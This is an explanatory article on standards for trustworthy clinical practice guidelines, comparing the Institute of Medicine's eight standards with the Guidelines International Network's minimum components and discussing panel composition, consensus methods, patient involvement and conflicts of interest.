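# Standards for Trustworthy Clinical Guidelines and Their Use for AI Safety Guidance

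## What a clinical guideline is, and the standards written for it

A clinical guideline is a document of recommendations for patient care, such as whom to screen for bowel cancer and by which test, when to stop an antibiotic, or how far to raise a kidney patient's haemoglobin. Clinicians use guidelines because they cannot keep up with the research. The number of randomised trials entering MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, grew from 5,000 a year in 1978–1985 to 25,000 a year in 1994–2001, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The Institute, now the National Academy of Medicine, advises the United States on health, and its report set out eight standards that a guideline should meet before anyone relies on it. The standards address why a busy professional should trust a document of advice. Anyone who writes best-practice documents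 for AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, faces the same question.

### Who makes guidelines, and who depends on them

For much of the twentieth century, guidelines were published expert opinion. The World Health Organization began issuing formal guidelines in 1977, and two years later a Canadian task force published the first that the field recognises as evidence-based, according to the short history in *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks*. The US Preventive Services Task Force followed in 1984. Today's guideline producers include medical specialty societies, advocacy groups for particular diseases, government agencies, health plans and commercial companies. Around 2010, an international database kept by the Guidelines International Network listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries. The main American catalogue, the National Guideline Clearinghouse,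 accepted 722 in 2008. The Guidelines International Network is an association founded in 2002, and by April 2025 it had members from 56 countries, including 119 organisations.

Clinicians are the most obvious users of guidelines, but insurers also consult them when deciding what to pay for, auditors and pay-for-performance schemes measure doctors against them, and lawyers use them in malpractice suits. People can therefore lose money or be denied a treatment because of a recommendation they have never read.

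The word "guideline" used to cover almost any of this advice. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine defined guidelines loosely, as systematically developed statements that help practitioners and patients decide on care. Its 2011 definition is much narrower, and requires recommendations to draw on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review finds, selects and appraises all the research on a question, using a method fixed in advance so that reviewers can't pick the studies they like. The Institute complained that some panels, the groups that weigh the evidence and agree on the recommendations, had picked studies this way even when good reviews were available. The definition excludes consensus statements and plain expert advice. The 2011 report acknowledges that such documents may have value but does not cover them.

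Even this strict definition allows a trustworthy guideline where research is thin. The committee gave the example of rare malignant tumours, where there are few studies but patients still need treatment, and reasoned that a systematic review still counts if it finds no high-quality studies. The panel must then report the gap, rate its own confidence and explain how much of the advice comes from opinion or clinical experience.

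### Why anyone wanted standards

In a study published in 2000, Grilli and colleagues checked 431 guidelines that specialty societies had issued between 1988 and 1998 for three basic items: a description of the people involved, an account of the search for studies, and an explicit grade for the strength of the recommendations. The Institute of Medicine reports that 67% of the guidelines did not describe the panel members, 88% gave no search strategy, and 82% did not grade the strength of their recommendations. Only 22 of the 431 met all three criteria.

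Grilli and colleagues measured only what the societies reported, and a society might have searched the literature carefully without mentioning it. This makes little difference to readers, who cannot tell an unreported search from one that never happened. The missing names were a worse problem, because without them nobody could look for conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement. A cardiologist who owns shares in the maker of a drug therefore has a conflict when the panel discusses that drug, whether or not the shares change the cardiologist's vote.

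During more than a decade of criticism, guidelines improved in some places and got worse in others. Grilli and colleagues found that, over the decade they studied, the share of guidelines with information on the search for evidence rose from 2% to 18%, and the share with graded evidence rose from 6% to 27%. Hasenfeld and Shekelle (2003) compared 17 guidelines from a federal agency, which had since stopped producing them, with later guidelines from other producers on the same topics. The later ones were "sharply and disturbingly poorer" in method. All 17 of the agency's guidelines had used multidisciplinary panels and systematic reviews, while 40% of the other producers' updates and adaptations used such panels and 60% used such reviews. In Canada, a comparison of 730 guidelines from 1994–1999 with 630 from 2000–2005 found that the newer ones were less likely to draw on a literature review.

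Grades were hard to interpret because a grade in one society's guideline did not necessarily mean the same thing in another's. Of 204 producers represented in the American clearinghouse, 158 used some scheme for rating evidence or recommendations, but 142 of the 204 did not identify where their scheme came from and seemed to have made up their own.

The clearinghouse had found that guidelines also contradicted each other on at least 25 conditions, and an official of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, complained to the committee of "dueling guidelines across specialties". Screening for colorectal cancer was the best-known case. In 2008 the US Preventive Services Task Force and a joint panel led by the American Cancer Society published guidelines within six months of each other. The joint panel, mostly gastroenterologists and radiologists, supported newer tests such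 as DNA analysis of stool and CT scans of the colon. The Task Force, made up entirely of generalists and methodologists (experts in finding and judging evidence), did not recommend them.

This case does not show which panel was right, though some observers worried that specialists were recommending their own services and that anyone could predict the advice from the membership list. The Task Force had commissioned a systematic review and a simulation of benefits and risks, but a member of the joint panel fairly pointed out that key steps in that process were still judgement calls. An outsider could nevertheless follow how the Task Force reached its conclusions, whereas the joint panel described its evidence review only briefly and did not explain how it had reached consensus.

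An opaque process can hurt a guideline's producer even when its advice is later upheld. In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended against antibiotics for long-lasting symptoms after standard treatment for Lyme disease. Patient groups feared that insurers would stop paying for the antibiotics, and Connecticut's attorney general, who had actively supported Lyme advocates, opened an antitrust investigation. His office questioned how the society had picked the panel, what conflicts of interest its members had, and why interested outsiders had had no chance to contribute. After nearly 18 months and $250,000 in legal fees, the society agreed to a one-time review by a new panel, which unanimously upheld the recommendations. Commentators called the affair political interference in medicine, with some reason, but the guideline did not explain how the society had chosen its panel,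 so the society had little to cite in its defense.

Appraisal instruments, which are sets of scored questions for judging a finished guideline, already existed by then. A 2005 review counted 22 of them, from eight countries, designed since 1995. Half descended from one that the Institute itself had published in 1992. Among other gaps, a quarter omitted transparency and external review. Their larger limitation was that users could apply them only after a guideline was published, so a producer about to convene a panel had no agreed standard to follow.

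### How the committee wrote its eight standards

In 2008 an earlier Institute report recommended a public–private programme to set common standards. Congress took up the idea that year in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act, which called for two Institute studies of the best methods, one for systematic reviews and one for guidelines. The Institute received the contract in July 2009. Two committees worked in parallel and published companion reports, and the guideline committee took the other committee's standards for systematic reviews as given.

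The committee examined more than 2,500 articles and drew on public comment and its members' expertise. Sixteen people and organisations testified at a public forum in January 2010, another 24 participants answered questions on workshop panels, and outside experts wrote four commissioned papers. The members used this material to decide by consensus what to require. They defined a standard as a process, action or procedure essential to producing results that are scientifically valid, transparent and reproducible.

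The evidence behind the standards was weak in places. The committee found no research comparing different ways of making a panel's work transparent, and no experiment showing that formal guidance for producers leads to better patient care, though it had observational evidence that producers with written procedures tend to make better guidelines. The evidence on panel membership was stronger, with systematic reviews showing that a group's composition affects its recommendations. Much of the rest is informed consensus, as the committee acknowledged. It expected others to pilot-test the standards and evaluate their reliability and validity, and it expected the standards to change with experience. They have not been revised since, according to *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* (Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guideline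 professionals about an update.

In brief, the eight standards are:

1. Transparency: the producer makes public, in detail, how it developed and funded the guideline.
2. Conflict of interest: candidates declare their interests before selection, members give up affected investments, and people with conflicts stay in a minority and out of the chair.
3. Panel composition: methodologists, clinicians and the people whom the guideline will affect all take part, including patients.
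4. Systematic reviews: the panel uses reviews that meet the companion standards and works with the review team on scope and approach.
5. Evidence and strength: for each recommendation the panel sets out benefits, harms, evidence and reasoning, and rates both its certainty and the strength of the advice.
6. Wording: each recommendation specifies the action and the circumstances, and strong ones are precise enough for someone to check compliance.
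7. External review: outsiders of every relevant kind comment on the draft, the public can see it, and the panel records how it responded.
8. Updating: the guideline carries its dates, and the producer monitors new research and revises when important findings appear.

The eight standards contain 20 specific requirements. The Institute of Medicine called on guideline producers to meet all eight, but conceded that some would need time and suggested that gradual adoption might be more practical for them.

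The committee discussed how a panel should deliberate, set the scope of a guideline and treat cost, but it set no standard for any of them. The Institute of Medicine explains that the committee could not think of a rule that would suit every panel. A panel could therefore meet all eight standards without deciding in advance how it would reach agreement.

### The Network's shorter list

Producers objected that the standards were too demanding, partly because of the expense. In a 2003 survey, the average American guideline cost $200,000 to develop, and distributing it could cost as much again. Qaseem, Forland and colleagues (2012), writing as trustees of the Network in *Guidelines International Network*, noted that many producers admired the existing long lists of standards but found them impossible to follow in full. They proposed eleven components as a minimum that a modestly funded group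 in any country could meet.

The eleven components cover panel composition, decision-making, conflicts of interest, scope, methods, evidence reviews, recommendations, the rating of evidence and recommendations, external review, expiry and updating, and funding. Most of these overlap with the Institute's list, but the two lists differ in how strict their requirements are.

| Subject | Institute of Medicine | Qaseem and colleagues | Comparison |
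|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Make the process public in detail | Describe the methods in detail | Agree |
| Declaring conflicts | In writing before selection, then discussed within the panel | Disclosed in the guideline, with an account of how the panel resolved them | Agree on disclosure; Institute sets the timing |
| Members with conflicts | None if possible, and never more than a minority | Excluded from relevant discussions and decisions "if necessary" | Institute stricter |
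| Chair | No conflict of interest | Neutral; need not be a topic expert | Institute stricter on conflicts |
| Investments | Members divest, and leave related marketing work and advisory boards | No requirement | Institute stricter |
| Funding | Made public; funders have no role in development | Disclosed, with the sponsor's role | Institute stricter |
| Panel membership | Methodologists, clinicians and affected groups, with a patient and a patient advocate | Health professionals, methodologists, topic experts and patients | Agree on the mix; Institute more specific on patients |
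| Evidence | Systematic reviews that meet the companion standards | Systematic review methods | Agree in principle; Institute stricter |
| Ratings | Certainty and strength, with reasoning and any disagreement explained | A rating system for evidence and strength | Agree on ratings; Institute wants more explanation |
| External review | Wide range of reviewers, a draft open to public comment, a written record of responses | Outside stakeholders review before publication | Institute stricter |
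| Updating | Three dates in the guideline, and regular monitoring of research | An expiry date, an update process, or both | Institute stricter |
| Reaching consensus | No standard | Process settled before work starts, and described | Only the Network |
| Scope | No standard | Objectives and scope stated | Only the Network |

The Network's and the Institute's standards differ most on conflicts of interest. Suppose that seven of a panel's ten members consult for the manufacturer of the drug being assessed. Under the Network's component, the guideline's producer could keep all seven if it published their ties, assessed the risk and judged exclusion unnecessary. The panel would fail the Institute's standard, which limits how many members may have conflicts. This limit is crude, since seven minor consultancies may matter less than one large shareholding, but an outsider can check it without relying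 on the producer's assessment of the risk. In 2015 the Network published a separate set of principles on conflicts.

The two sets of standards also differ on public comment. Qaseem and colleagues list members of the public among the people who may review a draft, while the Institute requires producers to make the draft available to everyone. The Institute also requires the panel to write down why it did or did not change the text in response to reviewers.

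The Network is stricter than the Institute on at least two points. Its trustees wanted the decision process fixed before work begins, which closes a gap in the Institute's standards. They also argued that a chair needs only general knowledge of the topic, because a chair who knows it deeply brings opinions that could bias the discussion. The Institute's rule would admit a leading specialist with strong published views only if those views did not amount to an intellectual conflict, meaning an attachment to a point of view that could sway judgement on a recommendation. Whether someone has such a conflict is harder to establish than whether they are a specialist.

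There are two reasons to give the Network's list less weight. First, Qaseem and colleagues chose the components by informal consensus, although their own article reports that formal methods give less biased and more evidence-based results. They said they wanted to start a debate and leave room for different views. Second, the Network is an association of the guideline producers who would be judged by the components. Its trustees therefore have a good sense of what is feasible, but they may also have been more lenient about conflicts of interest than a committee that Congress had asked for. They did not require the guidelines in the Network's own library to meet the minimum.

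Even so, the short list is still in use. The American College of Physicians completed a form organised around the Network's standards, *Guidelines International Network Standards for Clinical Practice Guidelines*, for its advice on COVID-19 vaccines for 2025–2026. Other societies use both lists. The American academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons (AAO-HNS) printed them side by side in *Standards for Trustworthy Clinical Practice Guidelines (CPG)*, but wrongly gave the Institute's entry under financial support as "Not stated". The Institute's first standard covers disclosure of funding, and its second keeps funders out of the work.

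### Making a guideline, reporting it and scoring it

Medicine now has many checklists for guidelines, and they are easy to confuse because the same topics appear in all of them. They serve three different purposes.

Standards such as the Institute's and the Network's govern how a producer makes a guideline. They are principles, and Wang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Correspondence on “Needs Assessment for Updating Institute of Medicine Standards”*, stress that the Institute never intended its list as a detailed handbook. A producer who wants step-by-step help can use the *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, which McMaster University in Canada built with the Network. It has 18 topics and 146 items for planning and tracking the work. Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, added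 an extension for producers who use AI in the process.

A reporting checklist covers only the information a finished guideline should give its readers. The main one is RIGHT (Reporting Items for Practice Guidelines in Healthcare), whose 22 items run from the title to the limitations of the guideline. A panel of 17 people with experience of guidelines or reporting standards settled the items over three rounds of voting. In *A reporting tool for practice guidelines in healthcare*, Chen, Yang and colleagues warn against using RIGHT to judge quality and against adding the items up into a score, because the items may not deserve equal weight. The warning about quality makes sense because a terrible guideline can still be well reported. For example, its producer might disclose that nobody searched the literature and that every panel member worked for the manufacturer.

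The most widely used appraisal instrument for scoring guidelines is AGREE II. *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment* explains how a newer instrument, NEATS, turns the Institute's eight standards into 15 scored items, three of them on the systematic review. Such scores depend heavily on what the guideline's producer chose to write down. The creators of the original AGREE instrument also cautioned that it measures neither a guideline's clinical content nor the quality of the underlying evidence, so a high score does not guarantee that the advice is correct.

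In practice, guideline producers blur these purposes, often deliberately. The Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario has written the criteria of both AGREE II and RIGHT into its handbook for making guidelines, according to *Best Practice Guideline Development Methods*. McMaster University tells users of its planning checklist that following the steps should raise their guidelines' scores on instruments such as AGREE.

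## Who sits on the panel and how it decides

The Institute of Medicine's third standard covers who should be on the panel. Under requirement 3.1, the panel has to be multidisciplinary and balanced, with clinicians, several kinds of methodologist, and people from the populations the guideline will affect. Requirement 3.2 adds a current or former patient, and a patient advocate or someone from a patient or consumer organisation. These members should take part at least when the panel frames its clinical questions and reviews the draft. Under requirement 3.3, panels should help them contribute, for example by training them to appraise evidence. The standard sets no panel size or quota for each group, so producers decide both.

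### Size, seats and the chair

A survey of 18 prominent guideline programmes found that panels typically had 10 to 20 members from three to five disciplines. Qaseem and colleagues recommend the same range, but they rely on their own experience and acknowledge that no good evidence supports a particular size.

Most of the research on group size comes from outside guideline-making. Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, reviewed 177 articles on how groups reach judgements. They concluded that a group's judgement probably becomes much less reliable below about six members and gains little above about 12, although the gains can continue for longer on hard questions. In one study of ratings of medical care, 16 to 28 judges were needed to rate a single case with a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But those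 judges only had to submit ratings, whereas panel members also have to talk to each other, and in larger groups a few people tend to do more of the talking. Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, put the best size for a small group at eight to ten, while noting that larger ones have worked. A panel of 20 is therefore hard to justify by reliability alone, and producers accept the extra members because they want more disciplines represented.

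The clinicians usually include generalists and specialists. The methodologists may be epidemiologists, statisticians or experts in guideline-making. Specialists often know details of how a study was run that never reached the published article, but knowing a disease well does not make someone good at judging research on it. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006) cites a study of people who write review articles, in which those with more expertise started with stronger opinions, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods.

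This kind of worry led Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), as it was then called, to strictly limit the role of invited experts. In the mid-2000s these experts sat with the panel and joined the discussion, but they had no vote and no part in the final wording.

The same worry leads Qaseem and colleagues to argue for a neutral chair who need not be a topic expert and whose main job is to get a balanced contribution from everyone. Some experiments support this. Murphy and colleagues report that groups came up with more options when the leader held back an opinion than when the leader gave it at the start. Someone also has to draw out the quieter members. Researchers who watched six consensus conferences, with 86 panel members, found that about a third took part continuously, a third now and then and a third hardly at all, and that people of higher status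 spoke more.

A generalist chosen as a neutral chair may not notice when the specialists pass over an awkward technical point. The Institute of Medicine suggests that panels consider having two leaders, such as a subspecialist and a generalist. There is little direct evidence on chairing. One study found that groups with a facilitator made better decisions, while another suggested that a facilitator may improve only the process and the group's cohesion.

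### Does membership change the advice?

Who sits on a panel affects what it decides, and the effect of medical specialty is one of the better-supported findings in this field. In the usual study, researchers give doctors a long list of indications, which are short descriptions of patients who might have a procedure. Each doctor rates how appropriate the procedure would be for each patient, normally on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then compare the ratings of different panels, or of different kinds of doctor on one panel.

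Murphy and colleagues found three studies that compared a single-specialty panel with a mixed one. A panel of surgeons judged gallbladder removal appropriate for 29% of indications, and a mixed panel for 13%. The surgeons rated 27% of indications inappropriate, and the mixed panel 50%. A panel of chiropractors rated spinal manipulation appropriate for 33% of indications, and a mixed panel for 9%. In the third study, on surgery to clear the neck arteries, the single-specialty panel was also more favorable to the procedure than the mixed one.

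The pattern also appears within mixed panels. Murphy and colleagues report a 1996 study by Kahan and others, who sorted the members of several panels into three groups, which were doctors who performed the procedure, doctors in related fields and primary care doctors. The table gives the share of indications that each group rated appropriate.

| Procedure | Perform it | Related field | Primary care |
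|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography (imaging the heart's arteries) | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Carotid endarterectomy (clearing a neck artery) | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Coronary bypass | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Coronary angioplasty (widening a heart artery) | 36% | 42% | 27% |

Primary care doctors were the least enthusiastic about all six procedures. The doctors who performed a procedure were usually the most enthusiastic, but surgeons in the related group rated more angioplasties appropriate than the cardiologists who performed them.

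A later review, *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006), broadly confirmed these results. It covered 22 studies of individual members' characteristics and 30 that compared whole groups. Again, practitioners who performed a procedure favoured it more than those who did not. People subject to a set of performance criteria were also more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Apart from specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that members' characteristics mattered, and no clear pattern by country. Five of the studies compared a single-discipline panel with a multidisciplinary one, and Eccles and colleagues report that the multidisciplinary panel was more conservative in all five.

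The choice of individual surgeon or cardiologist seems to matter less. Two similar panels rated coronary angiography four years apart and put 82 of 96 indications in the same category. No indication moved all the way from appropriate to inappropriate. Other comparisons found less agreement. When three groups of primary care doctors wrote plans for treating sinusitis from the same literature review, one group's plan was quite unlike the other two.

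None of this research shows that the mixed panels were right, and Eccles and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard to compare the recommendations with. Surgeons may favour surgery because they know the evidence on it better or because they know the alternatives less well, and Murphy and colleagues leave both explanations open. If the surgeons were right about gallbladder surgery, the mixed panel would have denied some patients a useful operation.

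The case for mixed panels therefore rests partly on argument. Where evidence is thin, panel members have to fill the gaps with interpretation, and members from different disciplines can check each other's interpretations. Disciplines may also legitimately disagree about what matters, and a guideline needs the support of everyone who is supposed to follow it. These are good reasons, but a mixed panel does not guarantee equal influence. In Kahan's study, the primary care doctors moved further towards the panel's initial median rating in the second round than the other doctors did. They may have learned from the specialists or simply deferred to them.

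### The 2008 colorectal screening guidelines

The two American guidelines on colorectal cancer screening look like a real-world version of these experiments. The joint panel of specialists, whose organisations included the American College of Radiology and three gastroenterology societies, backed stool DNA tests and CT scans, while the Task Force's generalists and methodologists did not. The joint panel also preferred tests that can find precancerous polyps, according to the American Cancer Society's *Health Groups Issue Updated Colorectal Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2008).

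The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Colorectal Cancer* (2008) recommended three established methods for people aged 50 to 75: stool blood tests, sigmoidoscopy (examining the lower colon with a scope) and colonoscopy. It judged the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of two newer tests, stool DNA and CT, but did not advise against them. For stool DNA, the missing evidence was about accuracy. For CT, the main gap was what happens to patients when the scan reveals something outside the colon that needs more tests, as it does in up to 16% of people having a first scan.

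The panels also worked from different assumptions. According to the Institute of Medicine, the joint panel adopted two guiding principles: screening should above all prevent cancer, and a test should detect more than half of cancers in a single use, because many people do not come back for repeat tests. The Task Force gave more weight to how well a test performs over years of repeated screening. In its simulation, a sensitive stool blood test every year gained about as many years of life as a colonoscopy every ten years, provided that everyone completed every test. The Task Force acknowledged that effectiveness falls substantially when people miss tests. A panel that expects people to miss tests has good reason to prefer one thorough examination, regardless of its members' professions.

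The Task Force fixed its methods in advance and kept the evidence review separate from the writing of recommendations. Critics of the joint guideline found no such separation, no stated process for turning evidence into recommendations and no grades for their strength. In *Screening guidelines for colorectal cancer*, an editorial on the two guidelines, Pignone and Sox (2008) found some of the Task Force's modelling choices surprising.

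With so many differences, the case cannot show how much of the disagreement came from membership. Membership may also have had an indirect effect, since gastroenterologists who remove polyps for a living might be more inclined to make prevention a guiding principle. Bernard Levin, a member of the joint panel, said that professional groups struggle to be objective together "because they see the world through different lenses". The rating studies are better evidence of the effect of membership, because the researchers gave different panels the same list of patients to judge.

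### How a panel reaches agreement

Most panels decide by informal consensus. The chair sums up the discussion and proposes a conclusion, and the panel adopts it if nobody objects strongly. This is quick, but an outsider cannot tell how deep the disagreement was or how hard the majority pressed the dissenters. The panel's opinion matters most when a review finds no evidence. *A demonstration of using formal consensus methods within guideline development*, a 2021 case study at NICE, notes that committees there commonly use informal consensus in such cases and warns that the most confident speakers may then prevail.

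Formal methods make people record a judgement privately before or after discussion, and combine the judgements by an explicit rule. Three are common in medicine:

- In the Delphi method, members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They never need to meet.
- In the nominal group technique, members meet. They first write down ideas alone, then present them in turn, discuss them and vote.
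- The RAND/UCLA method starts from a literature review. Members rate a list of patient scenarios privately, meet to discuss the spread of ratings, and rate the list again.

A panel can also discuss a draft freely and then hold a formal ballot. About 42% of organisations in one international survey reported using formal consensus methods, as did seven programmes in the survey of 18 leading programmes.

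Formal methods do at least as well as informal ones in most comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found ten studies that compared the nominal group technique with informal discussion. The technique did better in five, no differently in four and worse in one. Nine studies made the same comparison for Delphi, which did better in four, no differently in three and worse in one. In the ninth, it helped groups of six but not groups of three. Neither formal method was clearly better in the seven studies that compared them with each other.

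These results are weaker than they look from the counts alone. Researchers needed tasks with known answers, so they asked groups to estimate facts from an almanac or to rank equipment for surviving a crash on the moon. In their companion paper on group processes, Fretheim and colleagues doubt that such findings apply directly to guideline panels. They found one comparison on a real guideline topic, low back pain, in which the two approaches produced similar statements and the formal one was sometimes more specific. Repeated rounds of rating increase agreement among members, but it is unclear whether they make the group's judgments more accurate. The better argument for formal methods is that they keep senior members from dominating junior ones and leave a record others can check.

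### Quorum and threshold

A panel that votes needs a quorum (the number of members who must be present) and a threshold (the share of votes a recommendation needs to pass). Qaseem and colleagues want the quorum defined, but neither they nor the Institute of Medicine sets a figure for the threshold.

Suppose a panel has 15 members and a quorum of 10. Twelve attend, and 8 of them support a draft recommendation while 4 oppose it. Support is exactly two-thirds, so the recommendation passes under a simple majority or two-thirds rule but fails under a 75% rule, which would require 9 votes. If the rules count all 15 members instead of those present, support falls to 53% and the recommendation also fails under the two-thirds rule. The same happens if 2 of the 8 supporters have to sit out because of a conflict of interest, since 6 out of 10 is only 60%. The panel should settle its voting rule before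 anyone knows the count, because the choice of rule can change the result even when nobody changes their mind.

The definition of agreement can greatly affect how much consensus a real panel finds. Murphy and colleagues describe a group of 16 people who used a nine-point scale to rate how urgently patients in 438 scenarios needed treatment for blocked heart arteries. The group agreed on none of the scenarios if agreement meant that all 16 chose the same point, on 1.4% if it meant that 75% did, and on 23.2% if it meant that a simple majority did. When the researchers collapsed the nine points into three broad answers (treat, wait or do not treat), the whole group agreed on 11% of scenarios and three-quarters of it agreed on about 59%. A panel can therefore find more consensus by using broader answers, but its advice will be less specific.

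A high threshold is not always safer. Murphy and colleagues warn that the stricter the definition of agreement, the blander the statements that meet it. Leaving out extreme views also inflates agreement. When researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings from nine-member panels on coronary angiography, the share of indications with agreement rose from 28% to 50%. Murphy and colleagues recommend that panels report the spread of opinion along with the result. The invented panel above would publish its eight-to-four vote, so that a clinician who disagrees with the advice could see that a third of the voters did too.

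### Patients on the panel

Panels include patients partly because clinicians are poor at guessing what patients value. The Institute of Medicine cites a study of people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. They cared more than physicians did about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding the bleeding that treatment can cause. A panel of physicians alone could read the trials correctly and still weigh these risks wrongly. Murphy and colleagues' review describes another study, in which two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians listed the situations in which a stroke patient must be able to communicate. The two patient groups' lists overlapped by 52%, but the clinicians' list overlapped with theirs by only 37%.

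In practice, a patient member helps choose the questions and outcomes, comments on whether a benefit is big enough to matter, and checks that the text makes sense to other patients. In *It's Not Smooth Sailing*, a 2020 paper on public health guidelines, the duties of consumer members include checking how far the published evidence measures outcomes that consumers care about. Patients can also counterbalance specialists who favour their own services.

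*Patient involvement in guidelines is poor five years after institute of medicine* (Armstrong and Bloom, 2017) examined the websites, manuals and guidelines of 101 American producers. Only 8% required patients or members of the public on panels, and another 15% sometimes required them or called them optional. Of the 21 producers that belonged to the Guidelines International Network, 12 involved patients at least sometimes, compared with 11 of the other 80. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Armstrong and Bloom counted a practice as absent if they could not find it in public documents, and 13 producers had no accessible account of their methods. An international survey in 2008 got a higher figure, 39% of 31 producers, but it relied on producers' own reports. Producers remain reluctant. In the 2025 survey by Wolfkiel and colleagues, few thought that the patient standard still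 held as written.

Producers and researchers disagree most about training patient members. The argument for it draws on Eccles and colleagues' account of a programme in the north of England that tried four ways of involving patients. Individual patients who joined panels seldom spoke and struggled with the technical language. They contributed most on patient education, and the panels did not act on their suggestions. A single meeting with a group of patients ran into the same problems with terminology. A series of workshops went better because there was time to explain the technical steps, and the patients then made relevant suggestions, but the workshops took a lot of resources. A patient advocate who was used to talking with health professionals felt confident enough to speak up on a panel.

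Some doubters worry more about detachment than vocabulary. A member with a painful history or a campaign to represent may find it hard to set those aside, and testimony can disrupt an orderly review of the evidence. Eccles and colleagues suggest selecting patients who can weigh evidence objectively, as a producer should with any member. They also describe keeping patients off the panel and hearing from them at an open forum or through comments on the draft. The panel still gets their views and can deliberate in private, but patients lose their vote and cannot see how their comments are used. This would also fail requirement 3.2.

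One can fairly object to singling out patients for training, because many clinicians cannot appraise a trial well either, as Eccles and colleagues acknowledge. Fretheim and colleagues recommend offering training to panel members generally. Patients also don't need to be able to spot a flawed trial to say that a small benefit is not worth a year of nausea.

Research has not settled how best to involve consumers in making guidelines. A systematic review of consumer involvement in health decisions found only six randomised trials, none of them about guidelines. The experience in northern England is a good reason to explain the terms and the process to patients before the first meeting. NICE advocates at least two consumers per panel and holds induction sessions for them. It is harder to justify expecting them to appraise studies as well when the panel already has methodologists to do it.

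## How conflicts of interest are declared and managed

The specialists who know most about a treatment often have ties to the companies that sell it. The Institute of Medicine reports that in a 2002 survey of 100 authors of 37 guidelines, 87% had a financial relationship with industry and 59% had one with a company whose products their own guideline considered. Most said their panel had not disclosed or discussed these relationships. Only 7% believed the ties had affected their own recommendations, but nearly 20% believed industry had influenced their co-authors. People seem to notice such bias more readily in colleagues than in themselves, which is a good reason not to let panel members decide whether their own ties matter.

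### Money, employers and opinions

A financial conflict exists when a panel member could gain or lose money depending on what the guideline recommends. The Institute of Medicine includes consulting fees, paid board seats, expert witness work, industry-sponsored research, patents, royalties, shares and family members' financial interests. It also includes income from treating patients, so a gastroenterologist who earns a living from colonoscopies has a financial conflict on a panel about bowel screening, even if they receive no money from any company. Grants from governments and charities also count, as non-commercial financial interests.

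An institutional conflict comes from a member's employer or organisation, such as a hospital that receives research money from a drug's manufacturer. A patient charity may depend on the same manufacturer for donations, so patient representatives also have to declare their interests.

Intellectual conflicts are harder to define. The Institute of Medicine gives as examples writing a paper, or being an investigator on a grant, that bears directly on the recommendation. It also considers people conflicted if their work or professional group has a great deal to gain or lose from the recommendation.

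A kidney specialist who consults for a drug's maker, works at a hospital the maker funds, and led the drug's main trial has all three kinds of conflict. She could end the consultancy before joining the panel, but she can't undo her role in the trial, so a rule for managing fees may not work for the opinions she formed while leading it.

### From declaration to publication

Xun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*, examined 54 conflict-of-interest policies from guideline manuals collected up to September 2021. They divided a policy into four steps: members declare their interests, someone assesses whether those interests amount to conflicts, the producer manages the conflicts, and the producer publishes them.

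The table compares how the Institute's standard 2 and the nine principles that the Guidelines International Network issued in October 2015 address these steps. In the press release announcing the principles, the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015), the Network's former chair said that guideline producers had asked for guidance and that conflicts were often handled unsatisfactorily.

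| Step | Standard 2 (2011) | Nine principles (2015) | Policies covering the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Candidates disclose all current and planned interests in writing before selection (2.1). Members discuss them before work starts and explain how each could affect it (2.2). | The same definition applies to every member, and the producer settles it before forming the panel (2). Members use standard forms (3) and update them at each meeting and at regular intervals (5). | 54 of 54 |
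| Assess | No separate requirement | An oversight committee develops and applies the rules (9). | 34 of 54 (63%) |
| Manage | Members divest and leave related marketing work and advisory boards (2.3). Members have no conflicts if possible, and those who do stay in a minority. The chair has none, and funders have no role (2.4). | Producers make every effort to avoid members with conflicts (1). The chair has none, or a co-chair without conflicts leads (6). Experts with conflicts may discuss individual topics, with a balance of opinion (7). Nobody with a direct financial conflict decides a recommendation's direction or strength (8). | 35 of 54 (65%) |
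| Publish | Not in standard 2, though the committee's discussion of transparency calls for it | Interests are public and easy to find (4). | 28 of 54 (52%) |

All 54 policies that Xun and colleagues reviewed required disclosure, but only 19 defined a conflict of interest and only 18 listed the specific interests that members should report. The definitions also differ. The American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2019 policy counts payments of $5,000 or more in a year from one affected company. NICE asks whether a reasonable person would think that an interest could impair someone's judgement, or could appear to. A speaker's fee of $4,000 would fall below the Society's threshold but might well count as a conflict at NICE.

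The American cardiology societies' 2010 manual uses the term "relationships with industry" instead of "conflict of interest", on the grounds that a relationship does not necessarily imply a conflict. That distinction is reasonable, but somebody then has to judge which relationships are harmless. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the official responsible for the guideline makes this judgment with a director, consulting the ethics office if necessary. These officials also have to deliver the guideline, so they may be reluctant to lose a useful member. An oversight committee of the kind the Network wants has less reason to be lenient, provided its own members have no conflicts.

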